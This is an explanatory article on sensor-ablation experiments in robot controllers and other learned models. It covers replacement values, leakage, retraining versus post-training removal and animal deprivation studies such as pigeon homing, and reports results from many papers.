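# Removing sensors from embodied AI systems to find how their senses compensate for one another

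## What counts as removing a sense, and what counts as compensation?

In sensor ablation, researchers remove one input from a robot or simulated agent, such as its camera or its touch sensors, and measure how much worse it performs. Some want to know which sensors a machine can do without, since every sensor costs money and can break. Others want to learn how the machine's controller uses its inputs, and the size of the loss is evidence about that. When the loss is small, a common explanation is that the remaining senses compensated. Whether this explanation holds depends on what "removing" and "compensating" mean, and both words have several meanings.

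An embodied agent is a robot or simulated body whose controller receives sensor readings and acts on its surroundings. One example is a robot gripper that picks cups off a table. A camera on its wrist supplies images, pads on its fingertips register pressure, and encoders in its arm report the angle of each joint. The controller, a neural network, receives these readings many times a second and turns them into movements. Each kind of input is a modality, or sensory channel. The gripper's modalities are vision, touch and proprioception, which means an agent's readings of its own body, here the joint angles and the current drawn by the motors.

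Ablation is the deliberate removal of a part or an input to measure what changes. On the gripper, it can mean two different experiments. In removal after training, the experimenter takes a gripper that learned with its camera, cuts the image and counts the cups it still lifts. Its weights, the numbers set in training that fix how each input influences the output, stay the same. This experiment measures how far one particular controller relies on its camera. The trained network still needs an image as input, so the experimenter has to supply a replacement, such as a black frame, which can itself affect the result. In removal before training, the experimenter trains a new gripper from scratch without a camera and counts the cups it lifts, which measures how well a gripper can learn the job without that sense.

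### Lesions, deprivation and the homing pigeon

The method is much older than robots. In the early nineteenth century, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed what the animals could no longer do. If an animal loses an ability when a part is removed, that part was necessary for the ability, at least in that animal and under those conditions. Sensory-deprivation studies apply the same reasoning to the senses. The experimenter blinds or deafens an animal, or blocks its sense of smell, and observes how its behaviour changes.

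*Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explicitly connects these studies to robotics. Lesion experiments on live animals raise ethical objections, and it is hard to knock out one kind of receptor while sparing the others. A legged robot has rough counterparts of the animal's organs (an inertial measurement unit for the inner ear, motor encoders and force sensors for the receptors in muscle and tendon), and an experimenter can switch any of them off and on in software. Like lesion studies, robot ablation studies, as Yu and colleagues describe them, count a signal as important if performance drops without it. That comparison doesn't rank the signals or estimate how much each contributes. A large drop is decent evidence that the agent relied on the signal, but the absence of a drop is weak evidence that it did not, because animals'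 senses overlap, and robots' sensors often do too.

Homing pigeons are the classic example. In *Magnets Interfere with Pigeon Homing*, Keeton (1971) glued magnets to the backs of experienced pigeons to disturb any magnetic sense they had, and released them 17 to 31 miles from home. The birds with magnets often lost their bearings under total overcast, but not under clear skies at similar distances. Tests done only on sunny days would have suggested that pigeons don't use the earth's magnetic field.

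The original evidence is weaker than its reputation. Moore (1988), in *Magnetic fields and orientation in homing pigeons*, reanalyzed 35 experiments in which Keeton put magnets on experienced pigeons and released them under overcast skies. He found no significant overall effect of the magnets, using six statistics on the birds' initial direction and on the speed and success of their homing.

A newer experiment removes the supposed sense in a different way and reports a far clearer result. Lisowski and colleagues (2026), in *Homing pigeon navigation relies on superparamagnetic macrophages under overcast conditions*, depleted iron-rich immune cells in the liver, which they believe respond to the magnetic field. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How Do Pigeons Find Their Way Home?*, they trained 34 birds on a route of about 12 miles, injected roughly half with a drug that killed most of the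 cells, and released the birds one at a time on a completely overcast day. The untreated birds got home within 70 minutes, while the treated birds flew about aimlessly and came home only when the sun appeared on another day. If the drug had simply made them too ill to fly home, they would have stayed away in sunshine too.

The location of the magnetic sense remains in dispute. The geobiologist Joe Kirschvink, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, is not convinced that it lies in the liver, and LMU Munich's *An electric discovery* describes a 2025 study that places a magnetic compass in the inner ear. For the logic of removal, the organ matters less than the conditions under which treated birds fail. Lisowski and colleagues take the sun to be the primary cue. If they are right, treated birds home normally in sunshine because they still have that cue, not because the sun compensates for the missing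 magnetic sense. Instead, the magnetic sense compensates for the sun when cloud hides it. Untreated birds still get home under cloud and treated birds do not, which identifies the magnetic sense as the one guiding the untreated birds.

The effect of removing a sense also depends on the bird's history. Walcott (2005), in *Multi-modal Orientation Cues in Homing Pigeons*, reviews experiments in which pigeons raised with free access to the wind became disoriented when they could not smell, while siblings raised without access to outside odours did not. He also describes siblings from two lofts in the same Massachusetts town that were released under sunny skies at places where the earth's magnetic field is irregular. Birds from one loft oriented well, while birds from the other were disoriented. A removal experiment therefore measures how much pigeons with a particular upbringing rely on a sense,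 not how much pigeons in general do. The same caution applies to a trained controller.

### Three things that go by the name of compensation

Suppose the gripper has to lower its hand 10 centimetres to reach a cup. The camera image shows the distance, and the joint angles imply it because the table is always at the same height. The two channels are redundant because they carry the same task-relevant information. Redundancy depends on the signals and the task, not on how the controller uses them. The examples below are three controllers that training could have produced, where *c* is the distance according to the camera and *j* is the distance according to the joints.

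| Rule for lowering the hand | Both channels working | Camera removed (*c* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two: (*c* + *j*) / 2 | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| Use the joints only: *j* | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Use *c* if there is an image, otherwise *j* | 10 cm | 10 cm |

All three controllers have the same redundant signals, but without the camera the averaging controller stops halfway and closes its fingers on air. Redundancy therefore does not guarantee that an agent can still do its task after losing a signal. The joints-only controller is unaffected because it never used the camera. Only the last controller switches to another channel when the image disappears. Removing the camera cannot distinguish these last two controllers, since both lower the hand by 10 centimetres. Removing the joint readings would, which is the simplest reason to test more than one removal.

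People use "compensation" broadly, sometimes meaning only that the signals overlap, so that the information survives the loss of a sensor. That is better called redundancy. In the stricter sense, an agent compensates when it maintains its performance after a loss by using another channel in place of the lost one. The switching controller does this immediately and with fixed weights, because its rule includes a branch that applies only when the image is missing. Whether a trained network contains such a branch is an empirical question, and training with every sensor always working gives a network little opportunity to learn one. Experience may matter for pigeons in a similar way, since Keeton found that magnets often disoriented birds on their first flight even in sunshine.

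A third use of "compensation" covers an agent's relearning, or changes in a nervous system, after a sense is lost. Neuroscientists speak of cross-modal plasticity, which *Metaplasticity framework for cross-modal synaptic plasticity in adults* defines as changes in brain function after sensory loss that let the spared senses guide behaviour more effectively. *Cross-modal neuroplasticity in partial hearing loss* (Aguiar, Preman and Paul, 2025) distinguishes two forms: intra-modal compensation, in which the brain strengthens its processing of a remaining sense, and cross-modal recruitment, in which a remaining sense comes to drive brain areas that normally serve the lost one. For example, *How Senses Work Together* describes how the visual cortex of people blind from birth becomes active when they read Braille.

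The most telling experiments remove a sense and also disable the brain region thought to compensate for it. A resulting drop in performance is much stronger evidence of compensation than good performance alone. For example, deaf cats locate a small light at the edge of their visual field more accurately than hearing cats do. *Functional and structural changes throughout the auditory system* describes what happened when researchers temporarily switched off parts of the deaf cats' auditory cortex. Switching off the posterior auditory field eliminated the deaf cats' advantage. When researchers switched off the auditory field of the anterior ectosylvian sulcus, the deaf cats did much worse than normal cats, which suggests that this region had taken on work that visual cortex normally does.

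Changes of this kind also occur within the spared sense. Dresp-Langley (2023), in *The Grossberg Code*, describes opossums blinded early in development. Neurons in their touch cortex responded less strongly to the whiskers than those in sighted opossums, but each responded to a smaller area, and together they encoded the position of a touch more precisely.

Losing a sense does not always produce such gains. *The Cross-Modal Effects of Sensory Deprivation on Spatial and Temporal Processes* contrasts the sensory compensation hypothesis, that the remaining senses become better than normal, with a perceptual deficit hypothesis, that they become worse. For example, blindness can impair a person's ability to judge the height of a sound's source. The evidence on partial loss is even less clear. Aguiar and colleagues reviewed 15 neuroimaging studies of adults with partial hearing loss and found no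 strong evidence of cross-modal recruitment, and no study in which the neural changes accompanied better vision.

Researchers also disagree about how deep the changes go. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that brain areas do not take on new functions and that the brain instead strengthens connections that existed before the loss. They cite an experiment in mice in which a stroke destroyed the patch of cortex serving one whisker. No new cells began to respond to that whisker after the stroke. Neighbouring cells that already responded to it could come to respond more strongly, but only when the experimenters plucked the other whiskers and so forced the mouse to depend on it.

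This dispute makes little difference for sensor removal. Whether the cortex reorganises or merely turns up existing inputs, connection strengths change over time and through use. An artificial network's weights are the counterpart of these connection strengths. If the experimenter removes the camera from a trained gripper and leaves the weights alone, the touch pathway cannot grow stronger, however many cups the gripper attempts. Any remaining performance comes from what training had already put in place. A controller with a memory can change its behaviour during a trial, but only by a rule it has already learned. So a gripper that loses its camera after training, with its weights fixed, is not comparable to blind or deaf people, who may have had years to adapt. To study adaptation, an experimenter has to let the controller keep learning after the loss. Training a new gripper without a camera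 is closer to deafness from birth than to deafness in later life, because the new gripper never had a camera.

### Four readings of a small loss

Suppose now that the experimenter cuts the camera of a trained gripper and it lifts nearly as many cups as before. The result fits at least four explanations:

- The controller never used the camera. The image reached the network, but the weights gave it next to no influence on the movements.
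- Another channel covered for the camera. The controller used the image while it had one, and fell back on touch or joint readings when it did not.
- The task was too easy to show the loss. If the cup always stands in the same spot, a memorised movement will pick it up, and even a gripper that depends on its camera for cups in unfamiliar places will score well.
- The test was too small to detect the loss. Suppose the camera really raises the success rate from 75 to 90 per cent. With 20 attempts in each condition, the gripper without a camera will still do as well as the one with it, or better, about one time in seven.

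Only the explanation in which another channel makes up for the loss of the camera is compensation. More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a gripper may use its camera a little, in a task that hardly needs it, and be tested too few times to show the difference. The next step depends on the explanation. If the cup always stood in the same place, the experimenter should move it around. If there were too few attempts, running more will help. But more attempts with the camera off won't distinguish a controller that ignored its camera from one that replaced it with another channel.

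Bird researchers met this difficulty long before roboticists did. *A magnet attached to the forehead disrupts magnetic compass orientation* reports that studies in which magnet-carrying birds could also see the sun or use other cues tended to find no effect. Such null results are generally inconclusive, because the birds may still use the magnetic field under natural conditions. The paper adds that a null result can be interpreted only after the treatment has been shown to work in a setting where the animal has no other cue, and the same requirement applies to robots. For the gripper, this means finding a version of the task that can be solved only with the camera, such as choosing a red cup from among otherwise identical blue ones, and checking that performance collapses when the image is removed. If it does not, either the removal has failed or the gripper has a source of information that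 the experimenter overlooked.

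## What does the agent receive in place of a removed sensor?

A trained network takes a fixed set of inputs and usually cannot compute a movement when one is missing. *RAPID* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of unplugging a touch sensor while a robot was working. The robot had to pick up two blocks that looked identical to its wrist camera, feel whether their sides carried triangles or hexagons, and put each in its place. Control software with a fixed list of sensors crashed. A second version detected the disconnection, filled the touch channel with zeros and passed on a flag that marked touch as absent. The robot then kept working, but it placed the blocks correctly in only 14 of 25 trials, compared with 23 when the sensor was connected and about half expected from guessing.

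After researchers unplug a sensor, software still sends the network something in place of its readings, called the replacement value. This may be zeros, an error code, or the last reading before the sensor was unplugged, repeated until the trial ends. Two laboratories that both "removed touch" may have run quite different experiments because they used different replacement values.

### A zero from a touch sensor

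Suppose the cup-lifting gripper's fingertip pads read 0 newtons when they touch nothing and 4 newtons when they hold a cup. In training, the gripper learned to close its fingers until the pads read 4 newtons and then lift. If an experimenter sets the touch channel to zero, the gripper loses its information about contact and also receives a false reading, because zero means "no contact". The fingers keep closing and crush the cup. A gripper with no information about contact might have done better, for instance by closing its fingers a set distance and then lifting.

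A learned "missing" token is an input value reserved for the absence of a reading. During training, the experimenter sometimes withholds touch and supplies the token instead, so that the network learns to act without information about contact. *CoTacWAM* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a mask for the same purpose. The mask has three numbers, one for each of two touch pads and one for the wrist camera, and each is 1 if the input is available and 0 if it is not. An unplugged pad and a pad in empty air may both supply zeros, but the mask distinguishes them. Neither the token nor the mask works unless the network has been trained with it, because the network otherwise has no learned response to it.

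### What each replacement destroys and what it adds

Many current robot controllers are transformers, networks that divide their input into chunks called tokens, so the experimenter can also leave out a sensor's tokens altogether. If a controller built on a language model receives sensor readings as lines of text in its prompt, the experimenter can delete the sensor's line.

| Replacement | What it destroys | What it may add |
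|---|---|---|
| Unplugged device | The live reading | Whatever the driver sends instead |
| Zeros | All variation in the channel | A definite claim, such as "no contact" or total darkness |
| Average reading | All variation in the channel | A state that may never occur |
| Reading from another episode | The link to the present situation | A realistic but wrong state, such as a cup in another place |
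| Noise | Fine detail, and more as the noise grows | Movements or contacts that did not happen |
| Dropped tokens | The channel's whole content | An input shorter than any in training |
| Learned "missing" token | The channel's whole content | Nothing false, if training gave the token its meaning |
| Deleted prompt field | That line of text | An impression that there is nothing to report |

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the usual names for three of these in research on the internals of language models: zero ablation, mean ablation and patching ablation (also called resampled ablation), which takes a value from another input. He writes that researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled unless zero is the unit's default value. Even this exception needs care, because zero is the touch pad's default but is still false while the gripper is holding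 a cup. Zeroing an image is also a different intervention from zeroing its features, because networks usually add constants of their own during processing, so an all-zero image can still yield nonzero features.

Averages can be just as misleading. If the gripper spends half its time holding a cup at 4 newtons and the other half empty, the average is 2 newtons, a force it never applies. For cameras, the average is a uniform patch of colour. *DeRail* (2026) reports that five robot controllers given such an image each succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. Their published success rates with normal images were between 94 and 99 per cent. The controllers clearly can't do these tasks without pictures, but a uniform image is also unlike anything in their training, and these results alone don't show how much of the drop comes from that unfamiliarity.

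In place of live joint readings, *DeRail* repeated the first reading of each episode, which was correct at the start but wrong as soon as the arm moved. The paper acknowledges that this removes only updates to proprioception. The effect varied widely between controllers. One still succeeded in 87 per cent of episodes, another in 42 per cent and a third in 8 per cent.

A frozen camera image is false in the same way, but its effects differ from those of a black one. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) found similarly low success rates with both, but freezing produced more extreme joint movements, while a blackout after the gripper had closed could make it drop more objects. An experimenter who records only success or failure would miss these differences.

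A reading taken from another episode looks normal on its own but may not match the agent's other readings. For example, the camera may show a cup on the left while the joint angles belong to an arm reaching right. The substitution may also remove too little information, because if the cup usually stands in the same spot, an image from another episode still gives its approximate position.

Adding noise to a sensor's readings removes only part of their information, and stronger noise removes more. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) describes a test that adds random errors of 2 to 50 millimetres to an arm's sensed position. The test repeats the same errors whenever researchers rerun an episode, so that they can compare controllers fairly. Some information remains even at the strongest setting. If the errors are independent and the arm holds still, a controller can cut a typical error from 50 millimetres to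 10 by averaging 25 readings.

When the removed input is text, the wording left in the prompt acts as the replacement value. Suppose a prompt contains the line "distance to obstacle: 1.2 m". Changing the number to 0 indicates a collision. Writing "unknown" is accurate but draws attention to the missing reading. Deleting the line may lead the model to assume that the path is clear, and a later instruction such as "stop if the obstacle is near" still reveals that there is an obstacle. *DeRail* replaced the task instruction with "remain still", which is itself an instruction.

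### Losses caused by an unfamiliar input

Training adjusts a network's weights only for the inputs that occur in training. Suppose a controller sets an arm's speed by the rule 10 + 0.5 × (*b* − 120), where *b* is the brightness of the image, and the laboratory lights kept *b* at exactly 120 throughout training. Brightness carried no information, and the second term was always zero, so the arm always moved at speed 10 and training never corrected the weight of 0.5. If the experimenter then replaces the image with a black frame, *b* is 0, the rule gives 10 − 60 = −50, and the arm shoots backwards. An average training frame would have kept the speed at 10, so the whole loss in performance comes from the choice of replacement and none from removing the signal.

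*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar effect in a real robot controller. It examines an internal value attached to the marker that opens the model's text input. This value hardly varies between observations, and swapping in the value from a different observation changed the success rate by 0.0 points, so it carried almost no useful information about the scene. Yet setting it to zero raised the number of successes from 107 to 140 in 250 episodes. A second run of the zeroing test gave a smaller gain of 6 points, at the edge of statistical significance, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

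Blacking out part of an image can itself distort a classifier's predictions, a problem that Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, they blacked out square patches of photographs and recorded how a standard image classifier's labels changed. It labelled a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were blacked out. Across many images, the labels drifted towards a few such classes, and with a quarter of the picture gone, they mostly had no connection to what was still visible. The classifier seemed to be responding to the pattern of black squares.

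They found two remedies. A vision transformer that dropped the tokens for the missing patches mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one. Retraining the standard classifier on images with half the patches blacked out also reduced the bias. Choosing a softer fill colour is not enough. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that filling a region with its mean or any fixed value need not remove the information. For example, a grey patch in the shape of a cup still shows where the cup is.

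Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain-scan classifier that switched from "tumour" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. They measured this bias by comparing how often each answer occurred with intact and with masked inputs. As remedies, replacing missing pixels with their mean and dropping words from a text gave inconsistent results. On two sets of patient data, a model with built-in support for missing values showed more bias than the same model without it. A small linear correction to the model's outputs, fitted on pairs of intact and masked inputs, often worked at least as well as retraining. They tested only classifiers, which give one answer per input. A robot's wrong movement changes what it senses next, so the correction would have to stay accurate over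 hundreds of steps.

For robots, the clearest evidence comes from depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view and often leave holes where the measurement fails. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) reports tests of three controllers trained on complete depth images. With half a per cent of the pixels missing, success rates fell by 3.6 to 10.1 percentage points, even though so few pixels can hold little of the scene. At the hole rate of a real camera, two of the controllers did worse than versions that had never had depth, by 27.1 and 14.2 points, while the third showed no significant difference. Losing the benefit of depth should only have brought those two down to the level of the versions without it, so the damaged input, or the controllers' reliance on it, did additional harm.

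### When the signal survives its removal

An experimenter can also remove too little, so that the removed sensor's readings still reach the controller by another route. This is called leakage. It can happen because many robots combine raw readings into an estimate before passing it to the controller. For example, a wheeled robot might estimate the distance it has travelled by adding 70 per cent of the figure from its wheel sensors to 30 per cent of the figure from its inertial sensor. If the experimenter deletes the wheel readings from the controller's input and the robot drives as well as before, this doesn't show that the inertial sensor compensated, because most of the distance estimate still comes from the wheel sensors.

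To keep the wheel signal out of the position estimate, the experimenter has to cut it before the software computes the estimate, and again has to choose what to send instead. Zeros mean that the wheels are standing still. If the experimenter sends zeros, the estimate would be 3 metres after the robot has travelled 10, and this false position would reach the controller through an input the experimenter did not intend to change.

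Camera information can also reach the agent through another input. Yin and colleagues describe handheld grippers whose tracking software computes their position from camera images and inertial readings. If an experimenter counts that position as proprioception and blanks only the images, the agent still receives some visual information. In *FELT*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a route with a network that generates touch images from camera images. They trained controllers with a camera and real touch on four tasks, then fed them the generated images in place of real touch. They also trained controllers that never had touch. Each success rate below comes from 40 attempts per task and condition.

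| Task | Real touch | Real touch replaced by generated touch | Trained without touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a test tube | 52.5% | 45% | 35% |
| Nesting cups | 42.5% | 40% | 27.5% |
| Wiping with an eraser | 80% | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| Inserting a triangular peg | 77.5% | 62.5% | 60% |

Across all 160 attempts per condition, robots succeeded 101 times with real touch, 88 times with generated touch and 72 times when trained without touch. Generated touch is a promising substitute for touch sensors, but it would be misleading to treat the swap as an ablation of touch. Robots with generated touch had only 13 fewer successes than those with real touch, compared with 29 fewer for robots that never had touch. However, the touch channel now carries information from the camera, so the small loss does not mean that the robot hardly needs touch.

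An agent may also still have information from before the sensor was removed. A controller that stores recent images can reach for a cup after its camera goes dark, and one that plans several movements ahead will carry out those it computed before the camera went dark. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the controllers in *DeRail*, executes eight actions before it takes in new observations. *DeRail* discarded the unexecuted actions and cleared the stored context when it changed the robot's instructions halfway through a task. When a sensor is removed halfway through a task, these steps are as important as the replacement value.

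Leakage differs from redundancy, in which a separate sensor happens to measure the same thing. Redundancy leaves room for compensation, but with leakage the experiment has not effectively removed the sensor. According to *Let It Be Simple* (2026), LIBERO's fixed scenes let a controller estimate most of the arm's state from the images, without the joint readings. The scenes can also reveal the task. When the instruction became "remain still", four of the five controllers in *DeRail* still completed the original task in 46 to 60 per cent of episodes. In the group of tasks where the same scene fits every instruction, no controller did so in more than 13 per cent of episodes.

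### Checking a removal

The easiest check is to repeat the experiment with several replacement values. If zeros, averages and readings from other episodes all produce a similar loss, the result probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any one replacement. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) describes a similar control for damage to a language model's weights. Replacing weights with zeros or the overall average gave the same qualitative result, while using row or column averages added more variation to the model's text.

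Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, compared four replacements for the image features in a model that answers questions about pictures, to find which best exposed answers with no basis in the image. Their method scored 3.55 with zeros, 3.48 with a learned empty value, 3.22 with shuffled image tokens and 3.15 with noise. The first two scores are too close to separate on a test of 96 questions with a single automated judge. Zeros gave the highest score, but that shows only that they were the most useful for exposing such answers, not that they remove vision most faithfully.

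Different replacements can also produce similar scores because the task does not reveal the loss of the sensor, so the experimenter needs to know what an agent scores with no input at all. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) reports that the best policy in a simulated driving test issued one constant command and used no images. It travelled 15.7 per cent farther than a scripted controller and crashed a twelfth as often, although the scripted controller was a weak baseline. On such a test, a camera-dependent agent that brakes when given a black image could appear to have compensated. Watching the trials also helps. Two controllers in *DeRail* kept about 7 per cent success on one group of tasks without vision, and recordings showed that this was because the arm repeated a single motion that sometimes bumped a stove knob and turned it on.

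In a sham removal, the experimenter tests the equipment by passing the real sensor reading through the replacement software unchanged and checking that performance stays the same. Yin and colleagues ran a test that served a similar purpose, in which they unplugged the touch sensor and plugged it back in. The robot then placed the blocks correctly in 21 of 25 trials, close to the 23 it managed with the sensor connected throughout.

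An experimenter can test whether the remaining inputs carry a removed sensor's signal by training a separate model to predict that signal from them. The model's accuracy should be compared with that of a baseline that doesn't use those inputs, as Jin and colleagues' results show. Their model predicted from the wrist camera whether the gripper was touching an object, and was right 92.7 per cent of the time. A predictor that used only how common contact was in training was right 81.4 per cent of the time, so the camera eliminated about 60 per cent of that predictor's errors. The camera was much less informative about where on the pads the force fell, with an average error of 0.37, compared with 0.16 from touch itself and 0.49 from a guess based on each task's average. Removing touch from that robot would leave much of the information about whether there is contact, but far less about its pattern.

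Successful decoding does not distinguish leakage from redundancy, so the experimenter also has to trace the path of the data from each sensor to the controller. Nor does it show that the controller uses the information the separate model can extract. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a more direct test, which it applies to instructions. The researchers return the controller to a recorded moment, change only the instruction while holding the images, joint state, memory and random noise fixed, and compare the resulting actions. The same procedure would work for a suspected leak if the experimenter changed only the position estimate and checked whether the next movement changed. A live trial would still be needed, because performance on recorded data can be misleading. In *Let It Be Simple*, a controller without joint readings followed recorded demonstrations as accurately as the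 full one, but failed when it had to act on the consequences of its own movements.

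## Does it matter whether the sensor is removed before or after training?

Removing a sensor after training tests whether that particular agent relies on it, while removing it before training tests whether an agent can learn the task without it. An experimenter cannot infer the result of one test from the other. For example, the cup-lifting gripper might lift 90 cups out of 100 with its camera and only 20 when the experimenter cuts the image, while a new gripper trained without a camera lifts 85. These results would show that the first gripper relies on its camera even though a gripper can learn the task nearly as well without one.

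Each test can give a small or a large loss, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | New agent, trained without the sensor, does nearly as well | New agent, trained without the sensor, does much worse |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent loses little | The other channels are enough for the task. The trained agent either ignored the sensor or compensated for its loss. | The sensor helped the agent learn, but the agent can now act without it. |
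| Trained agent loses much | The agent relies on a sensor that the task does not require, or the replacement value misled it. | The agent relies on the sensor, and this training method finds no good way to do the task without it. |

When both losses are small, the new agent's success shows that the remaining channels carry enough information for the task. This makes compensation possible but does not prove that it occurs.

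A trained agent may still succeed after losing a sensor, even when a new agent trained without that sensor never learns the task. Once the experimenter replaces the sensor's readings with a constant, the trained agent is a controller that runs on the remaining channels. If it succeeds, those channels carry enough information for the task, provided that the sensor's information doesn't leak in another way and the agent isn't using a memory from before the removal. The new agent then failed because its training didn't find a solution that exists.

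Training without a sensor can also improve performance. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) compares real robots trained with and without readings of their own position. When the researchers changed the robots' working height, average success was 85 per cent without the readings and 0 per cent with them. For horizontal shifts, it was 64 and 6 per cent. The paper attributes this to the robots with the readings having memorised the training movements. The robots had two wide-angle cameras on the wrist that supplied what the task required, so the result may not hold for a robot that sees less.

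### Training a fair comparison

The new agent should differ from the old one only in lacking the sensor's information. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) describes a simple way to do this. The researchers trained four controllers to pull an object out of clutter: one with force and touch readings, one with only force, one with only touch, and one with neither. All four used the same network design, and a controller that lacked a channel received zeros on it in both training and testing. Because it had never received anything else on that channel, the zeros in testing could not distort its output.

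Leaving out the part of the network that processes the sensor can distort the comparison. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* compared simulated arms that had no depth input with arms that had the full depth-processing pathway but received one fixed value through it. Adding this pathway changed success by between −7.1 and +9.1 percentage points, even though it carried no depth information. In a cube-stacking task, real depth raised success by 17.1 points over arms with no depth input, but the fixed-value pathway alone raised it by 9.1.

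An agent trained without the sensor may also have started from a model that used it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, insist on comparing separately trained systems instead of altering a single one. In 45 simulated kitchen tasks, their model without position readings succeeded 54.6 per cent of the time, and the best of five versions with them succeeded 57.7 per cent of the time. But all six started from π0.5, a large robot controller that ordinarily receives these readings as text. The version without them is therefore more like an animal that lost a sense and had time to adapt than one born without it.

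Chance is a further problem, because two training runs with identical sensors can produce agents of different quality. Zhao and colleagues report a 3.1-point advantage for their best version, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.2 to 6.1 points. That interval accounts for variation in the tasks tested but not for variation between training runs, so the advantage is weak evidence. Removing the sensor after training partly avoids this problem, since the experimenter tests the same weights with and without the sensor. However, the experimenter still needs several trained agents to show that the result isn't peculiar to one of them.

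### Remove and retrain

The best-known argument for retraining comes from image classification. Attribution methods score each pixel of a picture by how much it influenced a classifier's answer. To check the scores, researchers used to blank out the highest-scoring pixels and see how far accuracy fell. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that accuracy might fall only because the classifier had never been trained on pictures with blanked-out pixels.

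"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" shows how much retraining can change the measured effect of removing inputs. The study replaced 90 per cent of the pixels in each picture, chosen at random, with the average colour. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent on intact pictures to 0.5 per cent on the altered ones, while new classifiers trained from scratch on the altered pictures reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to label the pictures was still there, but the original classifier could not use it in that form. The paper calls this procedure "remove and retrain" and argues that a replacement value counts as uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way.

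The main objection to retraining is that it produces a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the removed inputs may have been useless, or other inputs may have duplicated their information. If the information was duplicated, the original model could still have depended heavily on the removed inputs.

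An artificial dataset in the same paper illustrates the difference. It had 16 inputs that shared a source of noise, and only 4 of them carried information about the answer. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while that of retrained models held steady until they started removing the informative ones. They count the early fall as a failure of testing without retraining, but a model can use an input that contains only noise to remove noise from another.

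Suppose a model must estimate a quantity, here 3, from three sensors that share noise of 10. Sensor A reads the quantity plus the noise, 13. Sensor B reads only the noise, 10. Sensor C reads twice the quantity plus the noise, 16. A model that computes A − B gets the right answer, 3. If an experimenter sets B to zero after training, the model's answer becomes 13, but a model retrained without B can compute C − A and get 3 again. The test without retraining correctly shows that the original model relied on B, even though the task can be done without it.

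*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws much the same distinction for attribution methods. An applicant who wants to know why a model made a particular prediction needs an explanation of that model, while a scientist searching gene-activity data for the features that matter uses a model only to learn about the data.

Later work made the limits of retraining clearer. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs, using masks that did not depend on any model. Retrained classifiers reached 71 per cent accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28 per cent when they formed a single random rectangle, which removed more of the bird's shape. A scoring method can therefore do well on this test simply by marking compact patches. Blurring the pixel scores cannot add information about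 the model, but it lowered retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as a better result on this test.

A robot trained without a camera never lost one, so its success is not compensation in the strict sense. Retraining can show that another channel is able to replace the camera. Only testing the original robot with its camera removed after training can show whether that robot compensates for the loss.

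### Following a cable with and without touch

*Visual-Tactile Multimodality for Following Deformable Linear Objects Using Reinforcement Learning* (Pecyna, Dong and Luo, 2022) tested a simulated gripper with sensors removed before training and with sensors removed after it. The gripper had to grasp a cable at its fixed end, slide along it to the loose end and hold on. The cable's length, stiffness and friction varied between attempts, so no memorised movement would work.

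The agent received up to three inputs, each a short list of numbers that the simulator computed in place of raw images:

- Touch (T) gave the angle of the cable between the fingers and its position along them.
- Kinematics (K), a form of proprioception, gave the gripper's position and how far it had closed.
- Vision (V) gave the angle and position of the cable just ahead of the gripper, whether that stretch was visible, and how much of it.

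The agent learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. It gained reward for moving along the cable and for staying near the end, and lost reward for dropping the cable. For each combination of inputs, Pecyna and colleagues trained ten agents from different random starting points. Every 200 training steps, they tested each agent on ten random cables. The table gives the best average rate at which the agents reached the end and held it.

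| Inputs in training and testing | Best mean success |
|---|---|
| T | 12% |
| K | 11% |
| V | 77% |
| T + K | 16% |
| V + K | 89% |
| T + V | 77% |
| T + K + V | 92% |

Agents trained without vision scored 76 points lower than agents with all three inputs, those trained without kinematics scored 15 points lower, and those trained without touch scored 3 points lower. The 3-point difference could easily be chance. Each average is based on 100 attempts, and each figure is the best of about 250 tests made during training, which favours lucky results.

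Touch is enough to follow a cable, according to the paper, so the low scores without vision don't show that those agents couldn't follow one. But neither touch nor kinematics indicates where the cable ends, and sliding off the end brings a penalty. Removing vision before training therefore changed which strategy earned the most reward, and agents without it often stopped early.

Pecyna and colleagues then took the agents trained with all three inputs and withheld one input at a time during testing. Without vision, the reward fell further than without either of the other inputs. Without touch, it hardly changed. (One passage in the paper names vision for both results, but the plotted results show that touch was the input that made almost no difference.)

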